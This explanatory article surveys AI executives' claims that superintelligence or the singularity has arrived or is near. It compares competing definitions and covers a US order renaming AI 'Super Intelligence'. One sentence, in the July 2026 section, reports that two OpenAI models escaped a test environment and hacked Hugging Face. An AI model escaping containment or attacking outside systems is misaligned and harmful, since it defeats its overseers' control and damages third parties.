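# Claims by AI company leaders that superintelligence has arrived, and what they say it means for work and power

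## What the company leaders have said, 2025 to 2026

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. For years, AI developers spoke of it as a distant goal or danger. In 2026, several of them began to say that it had arrived or was about to, or that the world had entered the "singularity", a point after which AI-driven change is too fast for people to predict or follow. They draw conclusions from this about working hours, jobs and who will hold power. Independent researchers, economists and commentators dispute many of these claims, and some of the leaders disagree with one another.

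Most of the speakers run frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes Claude. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and is now Altman's fiercest rival, leads xAI, which his company SpaceX bought in February 2026, according to Fortune. Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. In August 2026 Google announced that he would hand over daily management of DeepMind and become chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The report also covers Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, which mainly sells the hardware others use to train their models.

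A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision. When OpenAI demonstrated its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, for example, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other or with humans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive work. It is a lower bar than superintelligence, and the company leaders do not always distinguish between the two.

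### 2025: "close" and "in sight"

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can escape. In the next sentence he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", so he was claiming that the process had started but not that superintelligence had arrived.

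Altman argued that existing systems were already "smarter than people in many ways", that scientists reported being two or three times as productive with AI as before, and that researchers could now use AI to build better AI. He called this use of AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, but conceded that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided. He said systems that find novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and robots that do real-world tasks perhaps in 2027. He described a singularity that "happens bit by bit", with each wonder soon becoming routine. His claim is hard to test because a gradual singularity has no arrival date, and he has since given several different accounts of how far it has progressed.

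On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. "Developing superintelligence is now in sight," he wrote, citing "glimpses" of Meta's systems improving themselves. He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable" and gave no example. Most of the letter describes what Meta plans to sell. Everyone would have a personal superintelligence that knows them well and helps with their own goals, probably through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. Meta had already named the unit in charge of this work Meta Superintelligence Labs.

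Microsoft did likewise in November, when Mustafa Suleyman, its AI chief, announced the MAI Superintelligence Team. Until then, according to Fortune (2025), a contract with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. The team's name therefore reflected Microsoft's new commercial freedom as much as a technical milestone. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) claimed only that reasoning models had taken the field past "an inflection point on the journey towards superintelligence". A month later he went a little further, saying AI was already "superhuman" at specific tasks, according to Çıtak (2025) in *Microsoft's AI chief says "superhuman" AI is already here*. That is a much smaller claim than the headline suggests, since even a pocket calculator outperforms people at a specific task.

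Nadella, Suleyman's superior, had already argued that a laboratory cannot certify its own breakthrough, though he did not deny that the capabilities were real. On a podcast early in 2025, he dismissed companies' own declarations of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said he preferred to judge by economic growth (The Decoder, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*). Developed countries were growing at about two percent a year, and he saw no AI transformation in that figure. In his outlook for 2026, he wrote of a "model overhang", which Storyboard18 summarised as AI capabilities advancing faster than their effect on the world.

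### January to June 2026: the first claims of arrival

Musk was the first to say flatly that the singularity had begun. In January 2026, on the Moonshots podcast with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, he said that "we have entered the technological singularity", and he too compared it to an event horizon. LaPresse (2026) reported the remark in its coverage of xAI's $20 billion funding round, which had just closed. Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he told Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock that there might be AI "smarter than any human by the end of this year" and no later than 2027, as The Star reported in *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026). The two statements are consistent only if the singularity can begin before any machine is smarter than every human. At the start of February he described Moltbook, a new social network where AI agents talk to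 one another, as the beginning of the singularity, according to Ma (2026) in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*.

Electrek (2026), in a hostile but specific account, reported that Musk predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when 2025 passed without it. His missed forecasts make his word weak evidence for the present claim, though they do not show that the claim is false.

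Amodei, who was in Davos the same week, forecast what he calls "powerful AI" but did not claim it had arrived. He pictures it as a "country of geniuses" with, say, 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. It "could be as little as 1–2 years away", he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, "although it could also be considerably further out". Reports tend to omit the second half of that sentence. Fortune (2026), for example, reported the essay as saying that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years". Amodei's predicted dates have been fairly steady. Lockwood, who collects such predictions, records him saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to come in 2026 or 2027. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying exponential "has gone about as I expected". He also distinguishes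 the invention from its diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, which he thinks could take one to five more years in white-collar work.

Huang's claim, from March 2026, depends on how AGI is defined. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether it would be five, ten or twenty years before an AI system could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, in Fridman's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. He explained, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He had in mind an agent that makes a small app, which a few billion people use for 50 cents before the business folds. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Huang thus counted one lucky, short-lived success as passing Fridman's test, and even then he called a company run by such a system only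 "possible".

Huang repeated the declaration on X in September, this time about OpenAI's Astra and without mentioning the billion-dollar company. It was his third such declaration, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. He plainly does, since Astra was trained on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia had just reported $96 billion in quarterly revenue.

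Hassabis chose his words more carefully and explained why. He closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 with the line "We're at the foothills of the singularity." A few hours later, he told Semafor that he and his colleagues had "debated it back and forth", and that by the singularity he meant "the era that we're in". Although that definition, taken literally, implies that the singularity has arrived, he said in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that he still expected AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029. He said that so far he saw only "soft self-improvement", meaning coding agents that make human engineers more productive. He admitted that he had used "a little bit provocative" terms because he wanted governments and economists to start preparing. At Stanford in June, he predicted that in ten years people would realise they "were standing in the foothills of the singularity",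 according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

### July to December 2026: from "in the singularity" to "on the eve"

In an episode of the Relentless podcast released on 25 July, Altman went further than he had in his essay. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, describing it as the moment he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table in a very not-serious way". He expected it to be "hugely positive". He also called the visions of some rival companies, which he did not name, "quite terrifying", and promised to push against them. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

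ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the singularity as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described it as AI that surpasses humans. These are different claims, and it is unclear from Altman's quoted words which he meant. Within days, Musk wrote on X, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity."

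Others quickly disputed the claims. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, and that nothing of the kind had happened. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answered "Experts say no", because AI could not yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term, and he judged Hassabis's "foothills" the safer word. He was slightly unfair to Hassabis, since Semafor had printed a definition of sorts in May, though not a testable one.

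Over the next weeks, OpenAI's leaders spoke of AGI. In an interview posted on 4 August, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), the company's Chief Futurist argued that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it, since most people have quietly got used to what the systems can do. On 3 September Brockman ended the press briefing on Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era." He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Gizmodo's fuller quotation is more cautious: it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked about this twelve days later, Altman accepted a working definition of AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically viable work. But he said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that too much attention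 to whether the threshold lies ahead or behind was "pedantic" and could make people lose sight of the magnitude of the change. He has a point, since a very capable system can be just as useful or dangerous without meeting a definition of AGI, but for the same reason, announcing that AGI has arrived gives the public very little information.

At the end of November, Altman and Brockman wrote about superintelligence as something still to come. They wanted AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart it gets, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

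A week later, on 6 December, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released an episode of its a16z podcast in which Altman talked with Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, and Erik Torenberg. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced the day before that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects the internet, and the hosts first asked about a call by OpenAI and seven other companies for a faster move to new kinds of encryption. In a Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), one of the hosts says people are now talking as if the singularity has already come. Altman instead said, "We are on the eve of the singularity."

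Altman expected the next generation of models, given enough computing power and some kind of feedback loop, to invent things that people could not have invented before, such as new chips, nanobots and perhaps a space elevator. He declined to make a confident prediction even for 2029. He was also more worried than he had been in July. In a passage quoted by Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, he said his confidence that "we push the button on full RSI [recursive self-improvement] and nothing goes wrong" was "not super-high", so there would have to be limits on how fast and how far it goes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, took this as a call for the laboratories to agree on those limits among themselves, while Sanders thought Altman wanted governments to set them.

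Altman said in June 2025 that humanity was past the event horizon, in July 2026 that it was in the singularity, and in December 2026 that it was on the eve of the singularity. Read as measurements of progress, these statements go backwards. They make more sense if he uses "singularity" loosely for a long transition and changes his wording to suit the conversation.

### Here, near, or a product name

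Altman said in July that the singularity is here, and Musk has said so since January. Huang and Brockman say that AGI is here, and Achiam says that it may be. None of them says outright in these statements that superintelligence in the research sense exists. Musk comes closest, since LaPresse reports that he described the singularity as the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence. But AI could be "superhuman at many things," as he puts it, and still fail at many others.

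Amodei and Hassabis say superintelligence is near, giving dates from about 2027 to 2030. Altman also said it was near in his 2025 essay and again in December 2026. Zuckerberg called it "in sight" but gave no date. Axios concluded in August that the architects of frontier AI increasingly believe the singularity's event horizon is behind them. That description fits Altman and Musk much better than Hassabis or Amodei. The article also noted that humans still choose the research goals and check the results.

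Meta and Microsoft also use "superintelligence" as the name of a team and of what that team hopes to ship, which is not a claim that either company has built it. Nadella fits none of the three groups because he rejects the practice of declaring such milestones.

The leaders have drawn conclusions about ordinary life since they first made these claims. In his 2025 essay, Altman predicted "whole classes of jobs going away" in a world quickly getting richer, and asked that superintelligence not be "too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time in productivity software, and warned against a future in which AI does all the valuable work and humanity lives "on a dole of its output". These statements raise four questions: whether the claims of arrival are true, whether people will work fewer hours, what will happen to their jobs, and who will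 hold power over the systems and, through them, over everyone else. One answer need not determine the others, since people could lose their jobs to AI well short of superintelligence, and the working week could stay as long as it is now even if superintelligence is real.

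## What "superintelligence" and "singularity" mean

Definitions of superintelligence differ enough that a machine can meet one but not another, and the company leaders seldom say which they mean. In the oldest, from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultra-intelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This leaves little room for argument, because the machine must be far better than the cleverest person at every kind of thinking. Good counted designing machines among those activities, and his argument for runaway self-improvement starts from that premise.

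### Definitions of superintelligence and AGI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom relaxed "all" slightly, to "practically every". His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. A machine that only calculates well would therefore not qualify. His *FAQ* (1998) uses "greatly outperforms" instead of "much smarter", which shifts the definition from minds to results. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* drops the word "best" and describes an intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans "in virtually all domains of interest".

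The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, defines superintelligence much as Bostrom does, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its signatories, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing such AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it.

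*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) places AI systems on a grid by performance (how well they do a task) and generality (how many kinds of task they can do). The performance levels run from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to Level 5, "superhuman", where a system outperforms all humans. A system can reach Level 5 narrowly, on one task, or generally, across a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. Only a general Level 5 system counts as artificial superintelligence. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, a 2024 paper that adapts the grid, marks artificial superintelligence "not yet achieved".

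OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that gives brilliant advice but cannot carry a job through to the end might meet the second definition but not the first. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's leaders, defines superintelligence only by comparison, as systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

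In April 2026 OpenAI became more specific. Its policy paper opens, as Patheos quotes it, by defining superintelligence as AI that can outperform "the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". This standard rises as AI improves, because people with better tools are harder to outperform. The quoted definition also leaves open which AI those people may use. If they may use the system being tested, it can outperform them only where their involvement makes the result worse. On that reading, OpenAI's definition describes the point at which human help no longer improves the result. Chess may be near that point already, since even a grandmaster can now add little to a top engine's choice of move.

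OpenAI said in the same paper that the transition was "already underway", according to The Decoder. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported on the day of publication that superintelligence "does not currently exist". The two statements are compatible, but the first could easily be misread as a claim that superintelligence has arrived.

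Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" rather than "AGI" or "superintelligence". He defined it in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and again in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and completes tasks on its own that take hours, days or weeks. It also runs as millions of copies, each perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. His phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" refers to all these copies together. Most other definitions describe how capable one system is, but Amodei's also includes the number of copies, which matters a good deal for their possible effect on an economy.

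Zuckerberg's letter on "personal superintelligence" describes whom the system serves but not how capable it must be. Suleyman also presents his "humanist superintelligence" in terms of its purpose. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* quotes him describing capabilities built to "work for, in service of, people and humanity". No test could show whether Meta or Microsoft had built such a system. The same is true of the capitalised "Super Intelligence", the US government's name for AI of every kind.

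### Breadth, comparison group, margin and independence

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how many kinds of task a system must master, whom it must outperform, by how much, and with how much human help.

The charter's "most economically valuable work" differs in breadth from Good's "all" more than it first appears. The charter excludes anything nobody pays for but includes plumbing and nursing, which Morris and colleagues set aside as physical. A system with no body could therefore reach the top of their grid but fall short of the charter, depending on how much of the economy's value comes from physical work. The grid has also drawn criticism for recognising only "narrow" and "general" systems. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 to treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees of it. The 2024 adaptation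 of the grid has a middle column, "broad", for systems that handle diverse tasks in several domains. Today's models belong somewhere in that middle, so a definition with only two categories makes people argue about which one fits.

The comparison group may be skilled adults, the best human in each field, or people working together. Good and Bostrom compare the machine with individuals. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had talked of a superintelligence "more intelligent than all humans put together", a much higher bar. The 2023 OpenAI post falls between the two, calling it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The phrase "all humans" in the 2025 Statement is ambiguous. It most naturally means each human individually, but a lawyer defending a company against a ban might argue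 that it means all humans together.

Margin is where most authors fall back on an adverb: "far", "much", "greatly", "significantly". Morris and colleagues ask for none, so a system that beat every human by a hair would qualify. One attempt to put a number on it is *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), whose top level, AAI-5, is superintelligence. For each family of tasks it compares the agent's average score, $q_A$, with that of a team of human experts, $q_H$, and divides the gap by its standard error:

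$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is how much the gap varies from task to task, and $n$ is the number of tasks. The suggested minimum for $m$ is 2.

This is a sensible check that a lead is real, but it does not measure how large the lead is. If $s$ is 10 points, the agent needs an average lead of 2 points on a test of 100 tasks, but only 0.2 points on a test of 10,000. A longer test therefore lets an agent qualify as "superhuman" with a smaller lead, which hardly fits the phrase "greatly outperforms". A better measure would set the required gap in advance, for instance as a minimum share of tasks on which the agent's work must beat the best expert's.

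AAI-5 also requires that the agent's self-improvement keep speeding up and that the agent score near the maximum on measures of coordination and physical action. A system that outperformed every team of experts and then stopped improving would not qualify. This definition of superintelligence includes part of the idea of a singularity. Separate definitions are better for asking whether one leads to the other.

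The charter and Amodei make independence from human help a condition, while Good and Bostrom do not mention it. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate axis, so a system can be superhuman while a person still directs it. A speaker's assumption about independence makes a large difference in practice. If a mathematician chooses a problem, discards nine bad attempts by a model and checks the tenth, which is a brilliant proof, the model has done something remarkable, but the result is the work of both.

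*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival ways of deciding whether AGI has arrived, rates the DeepMind levels highly for clarity about generality and autonomy. It rates them lower on how percentiles map to levels, and on procedure, because the choice of benchmarks, the certification of results and any later revision all remain tied to DeepMind, which wrote the framework. Nadella has made a similar complaint about companies that declare their own milestones.

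### Four test cases

Four imaginary systems show how much these choices matter. One is a chess program that beats every human player. Another proves a famous theorem but fails at routine office work, such as reconciling invoices or rescheduling a meeting. The third is a million copies of a model working together, each as good as a solid professional in every field but not as good as the best. The last outperforms any single person at nearly everything but does worse than a large company.

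| Definition | Chess program | Proves a theorem, fails at office work | A million expert-level copies | Beats any person, loses to a large company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | No | No | Only if they count as one machine and jointly far surpass the best people | Yes, if the margin is wide |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | No | No | Only if they count as one intellect and jointly far surpass the best people | Yes, if the margin is wide |
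| Morris and colleagues' general Level 5 | No (narrow Level 5 only) | No | Only if they count as one system and jointly beat everyone | Yes |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | No | Only if their joint work counts and the margin is wide | Yes, if "all humans" means each human and the margin is wide |
| OpenAI's superintelligence, April 2026 | No | No | Unclear | Only if it also beats people who have AI help |
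| Amodei's powerful AI | No | No | No, since each copy must surpass a Nobel winner | Yes, if it works unaided and in many copies |
| AAI-5 | No | No | Only if they beat expert teams and keep improving faster | No |
| OpenAI's AGI | No | No | Yes, if they need little supervision | Yes, if it needs little supervision |

The chess program meets none of these definitions of superintelligence. Bostrom used the same example in 2014, writing that Deep Fritz was not a superintelligence because it was smart only at chess. Morris and colleagues put the chess engine Stockfish at Level 5, but as narrow rather than general AI. So "superhuman", as Suleyman and Musk use it, can correctly describe a program that is not superintelligent.

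The theorem-prover also meets none of the definitions, even though a famous proof is the kind of achievement that prompts people to announce that superintelligence has arrived. Under the DeepMind grid, a system's general level depends on the minimum it reaches across most tasks, so its best result cannot make up for widespread weakness. Bostrom's "practically every field" allows a few gaps, but office work is too big a gap, because so many people do it and because it draws on several of the abilities he lists. The proof does show that one part of his definition may be within reach, so critics would also be wrong to dismiss it because the model made mistakes with a calendar.

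Nearly every answer to whether the million copies are a superintelligence depends on what counts as one system. Bostrom argued in 1998 that neither a company nor the scientific community is a superintelligence, because they are not intellects and they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. His example was that you cannot have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". You could have one with any of the copies, so his second reason does not apply to them. He also allowed that a superintelligence might be an ensemble of networked computers, and his 2014 book treated "collective superintelligence" as a separate form, made of many lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists. Good (1962) had already written that when machines communicate closely enough, whether to count them as one or as several is "a matter of definition".

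Whether the copies together would outperform the best people depends on the task. A million copies could easily split up the reading of ten million documents, but the work of finding one deep idea may not be divisible at all. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players, and he won. Copies of a model could coordinate far better than a crowd of voters and try a great many approaches at once, but even a million expert-level copies might not match one genius.

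A system that far outperforms any individual person but loses to a large company is a superintelligence by Good's and Bostrom's definitions, but it is nowhere near "more intelligent than all humans put together". This disagreement is the most likely to cause trouble in public debate, because a listener who hears "superintelligence" may picture something no institution could resist, while the speaker means something a well-run company could still outperform.

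### Whether intelligence has a single scale

All of this assumes that a machine's intelligence can be ranked against a person's, which some critics doubt. Fortune argued in 2024 that calling an AI "more intelligent" than a human is problematic because intelligence has no accepted definition. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so a single score is at least useful for humans. This pattern doesn't hold for machines, since a chess engine that plays better than any person can't write even simple text.

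The best-known attempt at a universal measure runs into a technical form of the same problem. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up how well an agent $\pi$ does in every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

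$V$ is the reward the agent can expect in that environment. $K$ is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for much more. But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the agent's score depends on which reference computer is chosen. If the environments that suit a particular agent have very short programs on that computer, they dominate the sum. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) notes that the choice of machine can make any software agent optimal.

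The usual reply is that comparison does not need a single number. A decathlete who wins all ten events is the better athlete, however the events are weighted. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines a superhuman AI in this way, by comparing performance in games, which it takes broadly to mean situations where players choose strategies. The AI must outperform the human in at least one game and be outperformed in none. Human experts must also judge its play to be at least average in every game, a condition meant for games in which "winning" has no clear meaning.

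This works, but it can rank two competitors only when one of them never loses. It can't rank the theorem-prover against the office clerk, because each beats the other at something. Bostrom's "practically every field" is less strict, but someone has to list the fields and decide how finely to divide them. The charter weights tasks by what people will pay for them, which is crude but does produce a list.

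So the objection defeats a bare statement that AI is now smarter than people, but not the claim that a system greatly outperforms the best people at nearly all of a stated list of tasks, which one can test item by item. The objection also matters for policy, because Altman and Brockman want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Such a limit would need an agreed way to measure the gap that is more precise than a word like "greatly".

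Performance may also be the wrong thing to measure. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, which is a test of learning. A model could pass every existing exam and still fail this test if it could not learn an unfamiliar job in its first month. Morris and colleagues partly address this by including learning new skills among the tasks a general system must master.

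### The singularity: Vinge, Kurzweil and Altman

The term "singularity" describes a change in the pace of history, and authors differ on how it relates to superintelligence. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern form in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected technology to create minds greater than human ones. These would speed up progress so much that existing ways of predicting the future would fail, much as physicists' equations fail at the centre of a black hole. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Because Vinge's singularity results from superhuman intelligence, anyone who uses the word as he did and says that the singularity is here is also saying that superhuman intelligence is here.

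In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later joined Google, described the singularity as a period when technological change is so fast and so deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He dated it to 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created each year to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He also expected people to keep up by merging with their machines, so his singularity is less of a barrier to human understanding than Vinge's.

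Altman's version of the singularity is more gradual than either of these. He wrote in 2025 that technological progress is one smooth curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". But an exponential curve looks that way from every point on it, so a person in 1900 or 1990 could have said the same. If that is all the word means, people have been in the singularity for as long as technology has been improving exponentially.

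Journalists, including those at ABC News, often use "singularity" in a fourth sense, to mean the moment AI can improve itself. Sanders describes recursive self-improvement as a precursor to the singularity or a synonym for it, and says the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold.

### Can people be in the singularity and on its eve?

Altman said "in the singularity" in July 2026 and "on the eve" of it in December. These remarks cannot both be true if the singularity is a single threshold. He might have changed his mind, but he did not present the December remark as a correction. In Stanciuc's fuller quotation, he was agreeing with other people, saying "I think the SF crowd is right".

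Both statements can be true if the word means a period in the July statement and an event in the December one. The period would be the climb along Altman's smooth curve, which he thinks has begun. The event would be something steeper that lies ahead, perhaps the point at which AI takes over its own development. Several of his other remarks fit this reading. In December he said that current models were "obviously capable of net new discovery", so he did think that something had started. But he also spoke of pushing the button on full recursive self-improvement as something nobody had yet done. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* still listed an automated AI researcher among the company's goals, along with ways for people to stay in the self-improvement loop.

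A remark Altman made in July counts against this reading. He spoke of being in "the moment" that he and his colleagues had once discussed, half-jokingly, over lunch. "The moment" sounds more like Vinge's event than like steady exponential growth, and it seems unlikely that AI researchers would have joked about the latter.

Or the boundary may be blurred, so that someone near it could fairly claim to be on either side. Altman hinted at this in January 2025, when he posted a six-word story on X, "near the singularity; unclear which side". He explained that one of its meanings was that it is impossible to know when the critical moment in the takeoff happens. If he still believes that, he could not have observed what he claimed in either of his 2026 statements.

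Vinge's test is whether people can still predict what comes next, and December fits it better than July. According to Sanders, Altman told his hosts that he wanted limits on AI so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". This implies that people can still make such predictions, so the July remark was premature by Vinge's test.

His own metaphor implies the same order. Someone falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon first, possibly without noticing, and reaches the singularity later, with no way to turn back. His June 2025 claim that we are past the event horizon is therefore consistent with his December 2026 claim that we are on the eve of the singularity. Only the July remark doesn't fit. The metaphor also fits poorly with his call for limits, since nobody past an event horizon can slow down.

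The period-and-event reading is the most plausible way to make both statements true, but under it the July statement means little more than that AI progress is fast and getting faster, and superintelligence is still in the future. On the same podcast in July, Altman said that people are "going to be much busier" than they expected in a "post-superintelligence world" (quoted in Tangermann (2026), *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to…*). Four months later, he and Brockman were still writing "as we look ahead to superintelligence".

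## Why companies use the word: government renaming, sales and legal risk

In September 2026 the US government gave the word another meaning by adopting "super intelligence" as its name for AI. President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Several companies then changed their own vocabulary, which makes it harder to tell what a chief executive means by the word.

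### What the executive order changes

Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The rule covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, Newsweek, 2026). It is not retroactive, and it applies "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless Congress or an agency changes them, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. In *AI by any other name?*, the privacy lawyer Dickey calls the change linguistic and expects organisations to have to manage two vocabularies, with "SI" in federal guidance and "AI" in state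 laws, contracts and their own policies.

Trump's order defines Super Intelligence using the existing statutory definition of AI in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*. That definition covers any machine-based system that, for goals set by people, can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It also describes how such systems take in information and build models from it, but it sets no minimum level of performance. A spam filter trained on examples almost certainly qualifies, as does a program that recommends what to watch next.

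The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose legislative language defining SI, along with any changes to the statutory definition of AI. That period ended on 28 November, and no proposal seems to have become public, though Kratsios may have submitted a draft privately. Giella, writing on 6 December, still gave the borrowed definition as the current one. Wiley Rein's lawyers expected Kratsios to build on his 23 September speech to the UN Security Council, which stressed growth, discovery and American competitiveness, and opposed new international bodies that might hold back innovation. A definition built on those policy aims might not set a threshold of capability either.

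Agencies have mostly complied, but unevenly. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, calls it a flagship effort on Super Intelligence but then uses "AI" four times further down. Half of the 12 Energy Department science projects in an announcement about "the frontiers of Super Intelligence" have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "AI". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that from next year Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models that have reached or are close to the "high bar of super intelligence". That would roughly restore the meaning researchers gave the word.

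The public prefers the old name too. In a YouGov poll taken the week of the signing, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence" (Lawler, 2026, *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*).

### Arrival by definition

Under the order, "Super Intelligence" means whatever the law calls AI. AI in that legal sense already exists, so Super Intelligence does too. It would also have existed under this definition twenty years ago, when a spam filter would have qualified. Official usage could therefore change between 28 and 30 September without any change in the technology.

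The conclusion that researchers care about requires a further claim, that these systems are superintelligent in the research sense. The order's statement of purpose leans toward that claim. In the passage Giella quotes, Trump declares that the leading models now go well beyond copying or automating separate parts of human thinking, and that they increasingly represent a new era. This claim about capability is debatable, and the definition that agencies must apply does not depend on it. But a reader who takes the purpose and the definition together could easily conclude that the government has assessed AI systems and found them superintelligent.

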